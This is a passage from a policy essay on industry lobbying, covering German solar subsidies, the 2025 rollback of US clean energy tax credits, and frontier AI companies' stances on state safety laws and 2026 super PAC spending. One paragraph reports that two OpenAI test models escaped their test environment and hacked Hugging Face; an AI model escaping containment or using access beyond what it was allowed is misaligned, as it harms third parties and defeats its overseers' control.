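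In 2012 the German government cut solar feed-in tariffs sharply and planned to end them for new projects once the country had 52 gigawatts of solar. Eastern states with solar factories, including some led by the chancellor's party, helped delay the cuts but won only modest changes. Solar employment fell from about 100,000 in 2012 to under 40,000 by 2015, although cheaper Chinese panels were already driving German manufacturers into bankruptcy. From 2017 most large new projects had to compete for support in auctions.

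People who already had panels kept their guaranteed price for 20 years, so more than a million owners had little financial reason to protest the cuts. Owning panels also may not change people's politics much. *Solar Panels and Political Attitudes* followed households in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom over several years and found that getting panels did not affect their interest in politics, party identification or trust in government.

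German solar recovered. Parliament removed the 52-gigawatt limit in 2020, shortly before the country reached it. But the earlier cuts point to a problem with policy feedback. As a subsidy succeeds, the industry gains members who will defend it, and the subsidy also becomes more expensive, which gives the people paying for it a reason to object.

### Rivals instead of a second product

DuPont could sell the substitutes for its own CFCs, so controls gave it a new source of profit. Most wind, solar and battery companies, by contrast, do not own coal mines or oil fields, so subsidizing them gives fossil fuel producers new competitors and little reason to stop opposing climate policy.

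Policy feedback is a slower and less certain way to build support than DuPont's change of position on CFCs. When DuPont switched, the opponents of controls lost their most important member and the supporters gained it. A new solar company adds a supporter of climate policy but doesn't weaken the opponents, at least until it takes enough customers to reduce their profits. Fossil fuel producers can also pay for lobbying out of current earnings, while a young solar developer expects most of its profits from projects it has not built.

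Some companies are on both sides of this division. Many utilities own wind farms as well as gas plants, and carmakers sell both gasoline and electric cars. These companies can profit from clean energy subsidies but can also do well without them.

### The Inflation Reduction Act

The US Inflation Reduction Act (IRA), which passed in August 2022 without a Republican vote, was the largest attempt to make climate policy last by creating industries that depended on it. It offered tax credits for clean electricity, electric cars and factories. A solar developer could claim a credit worth 30 percent of a project's cost, or 40 percent in an area that had depended on fossil fuels.

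The Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in *Can Local Economic Interests Affect Congressional Votes on Climate?* that Republican districts were due to receive 85 percent of the investment and 68 percent of the jobs. According to an article from the think tank IFP, the aim was to create incentives that would survive a change of government, not to win these districts for Democrats.

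Before the repeal, the Inflation Reduction Act (IRA) seemed to be building support among businesses and Republicans. According to Energy Central, ExxonMobil's chief executive, Darren Woods, said "we think the IRA makes sense", and carmakers urged Republicans to keep the electric car credits. *Who will oppose a repeal of the Inflation Reduction Act* (Mihan and Fankhauser, January 2025) identified 32 House Republicans who might oppose full repeal. In March, 21 House Republicans, led by Andrew Garbarino of New York, signed a letter defending energy tax credits. Four Republican senators, Lisa Murkowski, Thom Tillis, John Curtis and Jerry Moran, wrote a similar letter in April.

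The industry also lobbied heavily. SEIA's *Energy Companies and Investors Mobilize Lobbying Blitz on Tax Credits*, a press release from the main solar trade association, announced more than 100 meetings with members of Congress and their staff, and letters from over 1,850 companies. But the Republicans defending the credits had already begun to compromise. In a May 2025 letter reported in pv magazine's *House Republicans warn electricity costs will rise* (2025), they called the credits essential for investment but said it was "not unreasonable" to phase them out.

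On July 3, 2025, the House passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's main tax and spending law, by 218 votes to 214. If two Republicans had switched their votes, the tie would have defeated the bill. Bittle (2026) reported in *Biden's climate law is dead. The energy transition might not be* that about two dozen Republicans in Congress had said they wanted to keep clean energy incentives, but almost all of them voted for the bill.

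These Republicans had a weak bargaining position because they also wanted the tax cuts in the bill. Opponents of the credits made a more believable threat. Representative Ralph Norman of South Carolina withheld his vote until Trump promised to speed up the end of wind and solar subsidies, according to Inside Climate News' *Super PAC Targeting Conservatives Against Clean Energy Touts Fifth Republican Primary Win*.

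### Why some credits survived

According to *Glass Half Full* (Bermel 2026), the law canceled most of the IRA's grant and loan programs but kept most of its tax credits, often with new restrictions. It treated the main credits very differently from one another.

| Credit | What the 2025 law did | Who had reason to defend it |
|---|---|---|
| Wind and solar farms | Required construction to start by July 4, 2026, or operation by the end of 2027 | Developers and some utilities |
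| Grid batteries, new nuclear and geothermal plants | Kept the full credit for projects started by the end of 2033 | Utilities, technology companies and battery developers |
| Carbon capture | Kept, with more money for carbon dioxide used to extract oil | Oil companies and ethanol producers |
| Low-carbon fuels | Extended by two years, to the end of 2029 | Farmers and fuel producers |
| Buying electric cars | Ended on September 30, 2025 | Carmakers |
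| Making batteries and solar parts | Mostly kept, with limits on Chinese involvement | Manufacturers, including carmakers |

Tax credits were more likely to survive if they helped industries that Republicans already supported. The carbon capture credit pays oil companies, and low-carbon fuel credits help corn and soybean farmers. Nuclear power has long had Republican support. Wind, solar and electric cars had become symbols of Democratic climate policy, and their credits were among the most expensive, so ending them helped pay for the tax cuts.

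Some critics also thought the credits were a poor use of money. *The Inflation Reduction Act's Energy Provisions Require Reform to Benefit Society*, from the free-market think tank R Street, estimated that subsidies for wind, solar and electric cars cost $375 per metric ton of carbon dioxide avoided. That is about twice the EPA's 2023 estimate of the damage a ton does.

How the law treated existing projects probably mattered too. Wind farms already operating kept their credits for the full ten years, so their owners, like Germans with solar panels, lost little from the repeal. They might even gain if fewer new wind farms competed with them. Owners of factories that had already opened had more reason to fight, because a factory earns the manufacturing credit on each part it makes and would have been hurt if the credit ended.

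### Why the new industries didn't save the rest

The industries' age does not seem to have been decisive, because Congress cut some of the oldest credits most. The solar credit dates from 1978 and the wind credit from 1992, but both were cut more than the credit for large batteries that operate separately from solar farms, which first qualified in 2022. Youth may still have weakened the industries, since many of the factories had not opened by the 2024 election and had few workers to defend them.

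Two case studies also cast doubt on this explanation. The Kleinman Center's *Breaking Down or Charging Up?*, by Parrish Bergquist and Michael Shepherd, examines battery plants that Ford was building in Michigan and Kentucky. Local leaders praised the jobs but mostly credited their state governments, and they expected the plants to go ahead even if Congress cut the federal incentives. In Marshall Township, Michigan, opponents of the plant won three seats on the local board. In December 2025 Ford announced that both plants would move away from electric car batteries and that many Kentucky workers would lose their jobs.

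Another explanation is that the benefits were spread too thinly for voters to notice. Gazmararian, Jensen and Tingley (2026) surveyed 5,026 Americans in 2024 for *Why Biden-era clean energy investment policies had limited political returns*. Only 27 percent had seen a new clean energy project in the past year. The fifth of people living nearest to new projects were about 6 percentage points more likely to have seen one than those farthest away in the same state, but they were no more likely to credit President Biden. Respondents gave governors more credit, perhaps because governors and companies talked about the projects more than the White House did.

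Thin benefits can't be the whole problem, though. The Kentucky plant was expected to create one job for every 22 people in its county. Bergquist and Shepherd also found no increase in the Democratic vote in counties that received clean energy factories. Balkir shows that voters can come to like a policy without voting for the party that paid for it, because supporting renewable energy is different from giving that party credit.

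Partisanship explains the votes in Congress better. When the House voted in 2023 on whether to allow new tariffs on solar panels, most members followed their party, but each solar factory in a district made its representative more than twice as likely to support the tariffs, according to CSIS. That vote concerned only tariffs, and the solar industry was divided over them. Defending the IRA credits in 2025, by contrast, would have meant blocking the president's most important bill.

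The established companies that benefited from the IRA had other interests. ExxonMobil could keep its carbon capture credits while wind and solar developers lost theirs. Carmakers lost the credits for electric car buyers but kept the credit for making batteries, and looser emission rules would help them sell gasoline cars. Companies with old and new businesses could defend the parts of the law that mattered most to them and accept the loss of the rest.

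### China and the European Union

Evidence from Denmark counts against both explanations. If the main problem is that the industries are young, older ones should have more political influence. If the problem is that the benefits are too small, large local employers should make more difference. Denmark's wind industry has existed for decades, yet Møller found that people living near its large sites were no more likely to vote for parties that favor climate action.

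If American partisanship is the main obstacle, clean energy industries should have more influence where parties disagree less about climate. Evidence from Germany partly supports this, since state leaders there defended solar factories against their own party in 2012. But partisanship can't explain why low-carbon companies in the European Union lobby so little for measures against fossil fuels. New solar companies could hardly have been responsible for the EU's carbon market either, since it launched in 2005, when solar power supplied far less than 1 percent of the EU's electricity.

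China has huge clean energy industries and no party competition. By one estimate that Møller cites, these industries accounted for 40 percent of China's economic growth in 2023. Yet its use of coal, oil and gas grew at the same time. State-owned power companies build both coal plants and wind farms, so they can profit from expanding either. This fits the explanation based on established companies' mixed interests, although Chinese leaders also want coal for energy security, and companies have less independent influence in China. In 2025 China stopped guaranteeing prices for new wind and solar projects, so having a large industry did not protect that subsidy either.

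### After the repeal

Most of the expected growth in clean power is projected to survive the industry's defeat in Congress. Bermel used a computer model to compare the new policies with the IRA and Biden's power plant rules, and found that from 2025 to 2035 the United States would still add 74 percent of the clean generating capacity and achieve 67 percent of the emission cuts expected under the old policies. DiGangi (2026), in *IRA clean energy gains mostly on track despite OBBBA, says MIT study*, reported that large solar farms would generate 82 percent of the electricity previously expected. Solar is now cheap enough for many projects to go ahead without the tax credit.

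Factories have suffered more. In July 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations' *How OBBBA Reshaped U.S. Clean Tech Manufacturing, in Charts* reported that projects and investment had fallen sharply in many clean technology industries since Trump took office. The same month, *Megabill vote plagues Arizona moderate's reelection fight* (Cama 2026) described Representative Juan Ciscomani, a Republican who had defended the credits, explaining his vote for the bill as companies in his district laid off workers.

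The American Clean Power Association, which represents wind, solar and battery companies, is now seeking incentives for manufacturing and power lines, according to *Clean energy trade group turns federal focus to manufacturing, transmission incentives* (Tamborrino, 2026). Others in the industry wanted to punish the politicians who had led the repeal. Tom Matzzie, who runs an electricity retailer, helped start the Invest in Tomorrow Coalition, a super PAC that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money to candidates.

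The group spent $1.7 million against Representative Chip Roy in the Republican primary for Texas attorney general, $2 million to defeat Representative Andy Ogles in Tennessee and $1 million against Norman in a South Carolina Senate primary. Its advertisements did not discuss clean energy and attacked candidates on other grounds, for example by calling Norman a "MAGA traitor". The group got the result it wanted in all five Republican races it entered during the 2026 primary season, including an earlier one in which Norman lost a bid for governor.

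A single $5 million gift from Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who invests in clean energy, made up most of the $6.78 million the super PAC raised in the first half of 2026. Olson's theory predicts this kind of arrangement, in which one member with a large stake pays for something that helps the whole industry. The solar trade association distanced itself from the group. Its president, Tim Pawlenty, said "We're in the business of making more friends, not more enemies," according to Canary Media's *There's a super PAC battling anti-clean energy forces in the U.S*.

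Most of the Republican lawmakers the super PAC targeted lost reelection in November 2026, according to Canary Media's *Solar PAC got revenge on clean energy's enemies in Congress*. The PAC's money may not have decided these races, since the president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections and Ogles had other problems with voters. But Matzzie's aim was to make politicians afraid of opposing the industry, and they may become more cautious even if the spending changed few votes. The next congressional vote on wind and solar will be a better test, especially of whether Republicans from safe districts, who mainly worry about primaries, have become less willing to attack the industry.

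## How frontier AI companies have lobbied on safety law

AI executives and investors also used super PACs in the 2026 elections, and spent far more than the clean energy industry's group did. They were fighting over AI safety law, which is a new area. Since 2024, several states have tried to make frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, guard against catastrophes such as a major cyberattack or a biological weapon built with a model's help. The companies disagreed with one another about these laws, and some changed their positions.

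### California's first attempt

In 2024 California State Senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety protocols before training, install a way to shut a model down and submit to outside audits (California Office of Senate Floor Analyses, 2025). It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.

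OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener on August 21, 2024. OpenAI (2024) supported the aim of developing frontier models safely but argued that the federal government should regulate them, "rather than a patchwork of state laws". It also warned that engineers and companies would leave California. OpenAI listed three federal bills it had endorsed. As it described them, they would have backed a government AI safety institute, widened access to research computing and paid for AI education, without requiring anything of developers.

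Anthropic (2024), which makes the Claude models, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom on the same day. It had earlier offered to support SB 1047 if legislators amended it, and it judged the new version about halfway between the original and its requests. Legislators had dropped a state division that would have issued detailed guidance, and had narrowed the state's power to act before any harm occurred. Anthropic now thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but was "not certain of this". It still disliked the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm occurred, and it found the audit rules ambiguous. Unlike OpenAI, it doubted that Congress would act in time.

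CalMatters (2024) counted Anthropic among the bill's supporters, though the company's letter was a little less supportive than that. Elon Musk, who owned the AI company xAI, also supported the bill. Google and Meta opposed it. Google told legislators that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, according to Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024). Y Combinator, which funds and trains startups, and more than 130 startup founders signed a letter against the bill.

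Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29 for reasons that only partly matched the companies'. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) rejected the argument that California had no role in regulating these risks, and said a California-only approach "may well be warranted". He objected that the bill covered only the most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied strict standards to even basic uses of a large model.

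### SB 53

Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which requires disclosure but sets no safety standard. Its main duties fall on companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

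Legislators weakened the bill to reduce opposition. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed the changes, which included:

- removing independent audits that would have started in 2030
- raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million
- cutting the largest fine from $10 million to $1 million
- limiting some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm
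- stopping cities and counties from regulating frontier models themselves.

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, proposed in an August 2025 letter to Newsom that California treat a developer as compliant if it signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a US agency (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the code and was already working with the agency, so its existing commitments would have met the state's requirements. The letter did not name SB 53.

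Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on September 8, before the final votes. It would have preferred a federal law to a patchwork of state laws, but said AI would keep advancing without "consensus in Washington". It said it already published the kinds of documents the bill required, and argued that without a law, competition would tempt companies to disclose less.

Accounts of the other companies' positions conflict. GovTech calls Meta and OpenAI two of the bill's largest and most vocal opponents, but neither is on the official list of opponents from September 9, which consists of business groups such as the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet. Lima-Strong (2025), in *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*, reports that trade associations that include some of these companies urged Newsom to veto the bill. After he signed it on September 29, Meta called it a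 positive step, and OpenAI was pleased that it created a path toward "harmonization with the federal government". The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in OpenAI and many AI startups, complained that the law could squeeze out startups and entrench the biggest companies.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. As passed, it would have stopped companies from releasing unsafe models. The American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and investors including Andreessen Horowitz, sent legislators a memo against it, according to City & State (2025). The AI Alliance (2025), writing for open-source developers, also opposed it. Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act* reports reservations from Anthropic, whose co-founder Jack Clark said the bill was unclear in places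 and "represents a real risk to smaller companies".

Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, concentrated their New York lobbying on bills like this one, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed replacing the text with a near copy of SB 53. In the resulting compromise, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), legislators gave up the ban on releasing unsafe models and accepted a revenue threshold that exempts well-funded developers with few sales. They kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and won a new state office to oversee AI.

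Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on December 19, 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support for it, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and New York has already opened registration for the developers it covers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) | RAISE Act (signed 2025) |
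|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sought changes, then cautiously favorable | Endorsed before passage | Had concerns, supported the final version |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Sought another way to comply, welcomed it once signed | Supported the final version |
| Meta | Opposed | Welcomed it once signed | Lobbied on it |
| Google | Opposed | On neither official list | Lobbied on it |

### Overriding the states

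While states were writing these laws, parts of the industry asked the federal government to block them. In 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws to the tax bill that later cut wind and solar credits. Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* called the ban a top priority for Meta and Andreessen Horowitz. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. By August 2025 OpenAI, Meta and Google were pressing the White House and Congress to block state rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025).

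On December 11, 2025, President Trump issued an executive order aimed at curbing state AI laws. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later, according to *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (Levi, Cruz Melendez and colleagues, 2026). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so supporters of preemption still needed Congress. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said in 2026 that overriding state laws would be "the foundation of anything we do", according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026). Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, told CNBC that members of both parties disapproved of "preempting with nothing", meaning overriding state laws without federal rules to replace them.

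### OpenAI asks for stricter rules

In July 2026 two models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed this voluntarily. SB 53 did not require disclosure, because it counts losing control of a model as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury.

On August 21 OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing. Developers would have to monitor these models for serious incidents and strengthen their security. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that no other major lab had asked for changes to the law.

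Darren Kimura, whose company sells AI control systems, suggested that OpenAI's request for more regulation could also protect it from competition. He said the request "pushes more costs" onto smaller developers, though he also thought such protections might be necessary (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). His objection is weaker while the law's main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, but it would become stronger if legislators lowered that threshold.

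In September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) also endorsed four more California bills, on outside safety assessment, AI auditors, children's use of chatbots and the screening of synthetic DNA orders. OpenAI had not supported some of them, and said it changed its mind because of recent jumps in AI capabilities. It wanted states to adopt similar laws that Congress could later turn into a national standard.

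Lehane also wrote that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, though it supported SB 53 only after Newsom had signed it. The Illinois law goes further than California's. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

### Anthropic's draft federal bill

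On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Under Anthropic's bill, organizations that evaluate models would not need a license, and the government could block a model only by proving to a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

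The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic replied that this wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

The high bar for blocking a model fits Anthropic's objection in 2024 to letting California's attorney general act before any harm occurred. The preemption clause was more surprising, because in February 2026 Anthropic had given $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that opposes freezing state laws "without adequate federal safeguards". The draft is consistent with that position only if its own safeguards are adequate, which the safety advocates doubted.

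### The antitrust suit

The companies' growing support for caution also led chatbot subscribers to sue Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on September 18, 2026. The subscribers alleged that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce, but asking the government for regulation is usually lawful. The suit is therefore likely to depend on whether the companies agreed among themselves to slow down.

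Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said safety work did not need to wait for one. Nine days before the suit, Lehane had proposed that frontier companies work together on standards, including when development "should slow or stop". In November, most antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question opposed a formal exemption but said guidance from regulators would help, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026).

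### Federal lobbying

AI lobbying in Washington reached a record $130 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026). Most of the heavy spenders are large technology firms with many other interests. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) gives these totals for the second quarter of 2026.

| Company | Federal lobbying, April to June 2026 |
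|---|---|
| Meta | $5.99 million |
| Google | $3.57 million |
| Microsoft | $2.69 million |
| Anthropic | Nearly $2 million |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million |

Anthropic spent more than $3.5 million on lobbying in the first half of the year, compared with $3.1 million in all of 2025. OpenAI's quarterly total was its highest so far. These figures cover every subject a company lobbied on. Meta's lobbyists worked on children's safety and energy as well as AI, and Anthropic's worked on export controls, which the government had used in June to force the company to withdraw two models.

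### Two networks of super PACs

Leading the Future, a super PAC launched in August 2025, favors light regulation and a single national framework that overrides state laws. According to *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms* (Stan, 2026), its largest donors include Andreessen Horowitz founders Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna. CNBC did not name OpenAI itself as a donor.

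Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has mostly defended state laws, though its leader, Brad Carson, told CNBC that preemption would be natural if Congress passed a comprehensive law. Anthropic gave the network's nonprofit, Public First Action, a second $20 million in July 2026, for a total of $40 million.

Anthropic does not allow Public First Action to spend that money on elections, as Sledge (2026) explains in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. The money pays for policy and public education work, but it could still help the network's campaigns indirectly by freeing other donors' money for them. Public First Action does not disclose its donors. It gave nearly $10 million to one of its super PACs in the second quarter, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. Amodei personally gave $1 million to the network's main super PAC.

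| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Raised, by its own account | $125 million by the end of 2025 | $80 million by the end of June 2026 |
| Spent on congressional races by the end of June 2026 | More than $24 million | $20 million |
| Cash in super PACs at the end of June 2026 | $31.5 million in the main one | About $2.1 million in three |

Leading the Future says it has raised much more than its filings suggest. It had spent $24 million, still held $31.5 million and had just transferred $20 million to affiliates, which adds up to about $75 million. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* also gives a total of more than $75 million. The rest of the amount the group says it raised could be unpaid pledges, or money in groups that don't report to the Federal Election Commission.

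Other companies spent on state politics. Meta funded super PACs in Texas and California, and it and Google backed another for California's legislative races.

### The contest over Alex Bores

The most expensive fight was the June 2026 Democratic primary for an open seat in New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, according to Stan. Sledge puts the two networks' combined spending slightly lower, at $21.3 million. Chris Larsen, the cryptocurrency billionaire who also funded the clean energy super PAC, started a separate group that spent nearly $2 million for Bores.

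An early advertisement against Bores warned of a "chaotic patchwork of state rules". Yet Leading the Future told CNBC that it supported the RAISE Act as signed. It opposed Bores largely because he had pushed for the stricter version.

Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is weak evidence of whether Democratic voters wanted stricter AI laws. Its effect on other politicians may matter more. Before the vote, the researcher Molly White told Michigan Public that the winning side would use its victories to threaten other candidates.

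### The November results

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to Stan. More than $50 million of this went to primaries. Sledge found that by late October, as public anger grew over data centers and jobs, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The most Leading the Future spent on a competitive general election race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. In Fortune's count of the closest races, most of the Republicans backed by either network also lost.

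Many reports combine these groups with the cryptocurrency industry's. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) puts their total spending at $250 million, including $170 million from crypto. Most of the money they spent in competitive races backed losing candidates, though the results can look better when counted by race. Fairshake, the main crypto network, won 10 of its 18 competitive races, but about half of its $154.5 million went to candidates who lost. The most expensive defeat was a $64 million crypto campaign that failed to keep Sherrod Brown out of the Senate.

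Win rates can overstate a group's influence, because a group can easily raise its rate by backing candidates who were going to win anyway. By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported had won their primaries, and Bores was the only candidate backed by Public First who had lost. Most of Leading the Future's general election money went to safe seats.

Public First called the November results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". It had reason to say so, but its own side had also spent its largest sum on a candidate who lost. Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future still had just over $20 million after the election.

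*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress. From January, Republicans who want to override state AI laws will therefore need Democratic votes in both chambers. In August, Lehane predicted that a national law with mandatory safety standards could come in early 2027, once the new Congress arrived.

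## Whether AI companies resemble CFC producers or fossil fuel companies

If Congress takes up a national AI safety law in 2027, frontier AI companies' response will probably depend on its rules. They have already accepted laws that require disclosure. A law that could keep their models off the market would put far more of their value at risk, and most of them would then resemble fossil fuel companies more than DuPont.

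### What AI companies have at stake

CFCs brought in 2 percent of DuPont's revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic sell little except AI models and products built on them, and each was worth close to $1 trillion in September 2026, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). On this factor, they are clearly closer to coal companies than to DuPont. Google, Meta and Microsoft are in between because they have other large businesses.

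But the share of a company's business at risk does not by itself predict its position on regulation. Anthropic cautiously favored California's SB 1047 in 2024, while Google and Meta, which had less of their business at risk, opposed it. Perhaps Anthropic did not expect the bill to stop it from selling its models.

AI companies' assets are harder to compare with those of either industry. Their chips and data centers would keep some value if governments limited training, because a company could use them to run existing models or rent them out, while an oil field has almost no other use. But if every developer had to cut back on training at once, they would all have spare computing power to sell, and its price would fall. No major government has limited training, so any estimate of how far the price would fall is a guess.

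Models lose their value quickly even without regulation. Suppose a new model earns $500 million a month for ten months, until a better one replaces it. A ban on releasing the model would cost its developer the full $5 billion. A testing rule that delays the release by a month would cost $500 million if competitors release theirs on time, but very little if it delays everyone, because the better model would also arrive a month later. Developers therefore have a strong reason to want any testing rule to cover their competitors, as DuPont had with CFC limits.

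### Is there a safer substitute?

DuPont could replace CFCs with other molecules, and regulators could compare them by ozone-depleting potential. HCFC-123, for example, had less than 2 percent of the potential of CFC-12, as Maxwell and Briscoe note. Nobody has a comparable number for AI models. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), the company's proposal for a federal law, calls the discipline of evaluating frontier AI "young". Developers also add safeguards to the same models they are making more capable, rather than switching to a separate, safer product.

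A law could still create a market for safety. A business choosing a model has little reason to pay extra for one that refuses to help strangers build weapons, just as refrigerator makers had little reason to pay extra to protect the ozone layer. If a law kept models without such safeguards off the market, developers that already had good safeguards would gain customers. The advantage might not last, though, because competitors could probably catch up faster than a chemical company could build a new plant. AI companies seem closer to fossil fuel companies here, but better safety methods could change that.

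### Developers, investors and chip makers

Maxwell and Briscoe argue that when some producers gain more from a rule than others, environmentalists can form coalitions of "the green and the greedy". The AI industry has divisions of this kind. Fortune (2024) contrasted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who supports some regulation, with Marc Andreessen, who had called regulating AI "the foundation of a new totalitarianism". Andreessen's firm has invested in scores of AI companies, and an investor like that has to worry about rules that would burden companies still too small to have a compliance department.

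Chip makers such as Nvidia sell to many competing developers, so they can be fairly indifferent to which one wins, but a limit on training would hurt them regardless. Open-weight developers, which let anyone download their models, are more like coal companies. They cannot recall a model or monitor its use once other people have copies, so a rule that costs OpenAI a modest amount could force them to stop releasing models this way.

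Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, found that virtually every sector lobbied on AI in 2025, and that software and services companies accounted for only 30 percent of the lobbyists. Some of the other industries may want AI restricted. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that lawyers, health care companies and others whose income AI threatens could also try to capture a regulator. This mix of interests looks much more like the politics of energy than the politics of CFCs, where five producers had similar long-term interests.

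### Which rules threaten the business

| Kind of rule | What a developer could lose | Who has most reason to object |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing safety plans and reporting incidents | Staff time and some secrecy | Few companies |
| Outside testing before release | Weeks of sales, mainly if competitors avoid the delay | Open-weight and mid-sized developers |
| Licensing, or government power to block a model | All the income from a model that fails | Developers and their investors |
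| Liability for harm | Damages that are hard to predict or insure | Developers whose models strangers can modify |
| Limits on training | Future models and part of the value of chips | Chip makers and the leading developers |

A company can support the first two and fight the rest without contradicting itself. Most state laws fall near the top of the table. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state bills had made little progress by June 2026, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law.

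Companies that already did what those laws required gave up little by supporting them. Anthropic says much of its compliance plan for California's SB 53 "reflects an evolution of practices we've followed for years". Its endorsement may have helped the bill pass, but it is weak evidence of how the company would respond to a rule that forced it to give up a model.

### Could a safety-minded developer play DuPont's part?

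In June 2026 Anthropic asked for much more than disclosure. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed regulating frontier models as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Outside testers would check the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a release.

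A leading developer that supports such a rule could help regulators as DuPont did in 1986, when it admitted that substitutes were about five years away. That admission made it harder to call CFC limits impractical. If a company with some of the best models says it can submit to outside tests and still make money, its competitors will struggle to argue that testing would ruin them. Its support would also break the industry's consensus. An expert interviewed for a 2024 study of AI lobbying called such consensus "by far the biggest channel of influence", because governments often defer to it.

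The company's motives could include profit, as DuPont's did when it changed its position. Other companies show some sign of moving the same way. Amodei wrote that Anthropic's peers were coming around to positions it had held for years, and by September 2026 OpenAI was calling for mandatory national safety requirements. But OpenAI gave recent jumps in AI capabilities as its reason, so Anthropic's example may have had little influence.

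#### The entrenchment objection

Critics say that such support mainly protects large companies from smaller ones. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Amodei's proposals would bring accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, argued that big business does not need to capture regulations it created. Another opinion article, the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon*, predicted that the next breakthroughs would come from small developers and warned against burdening them.

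The history of CFCs supports this worry. Maxwell and Briscoe describe the large producers as joint winners from the treaty, and small producers, especially in developing countries, as its main losers. When governments revised the treaty in London in 1990, they promised developing countries easier access to substitute technology but refused to make companies license it. The treaty protected the ozone layer and also helped DuPont against smaller competitors. An AI developer that supported effective controls, as DuPont did, could also entrench itself.

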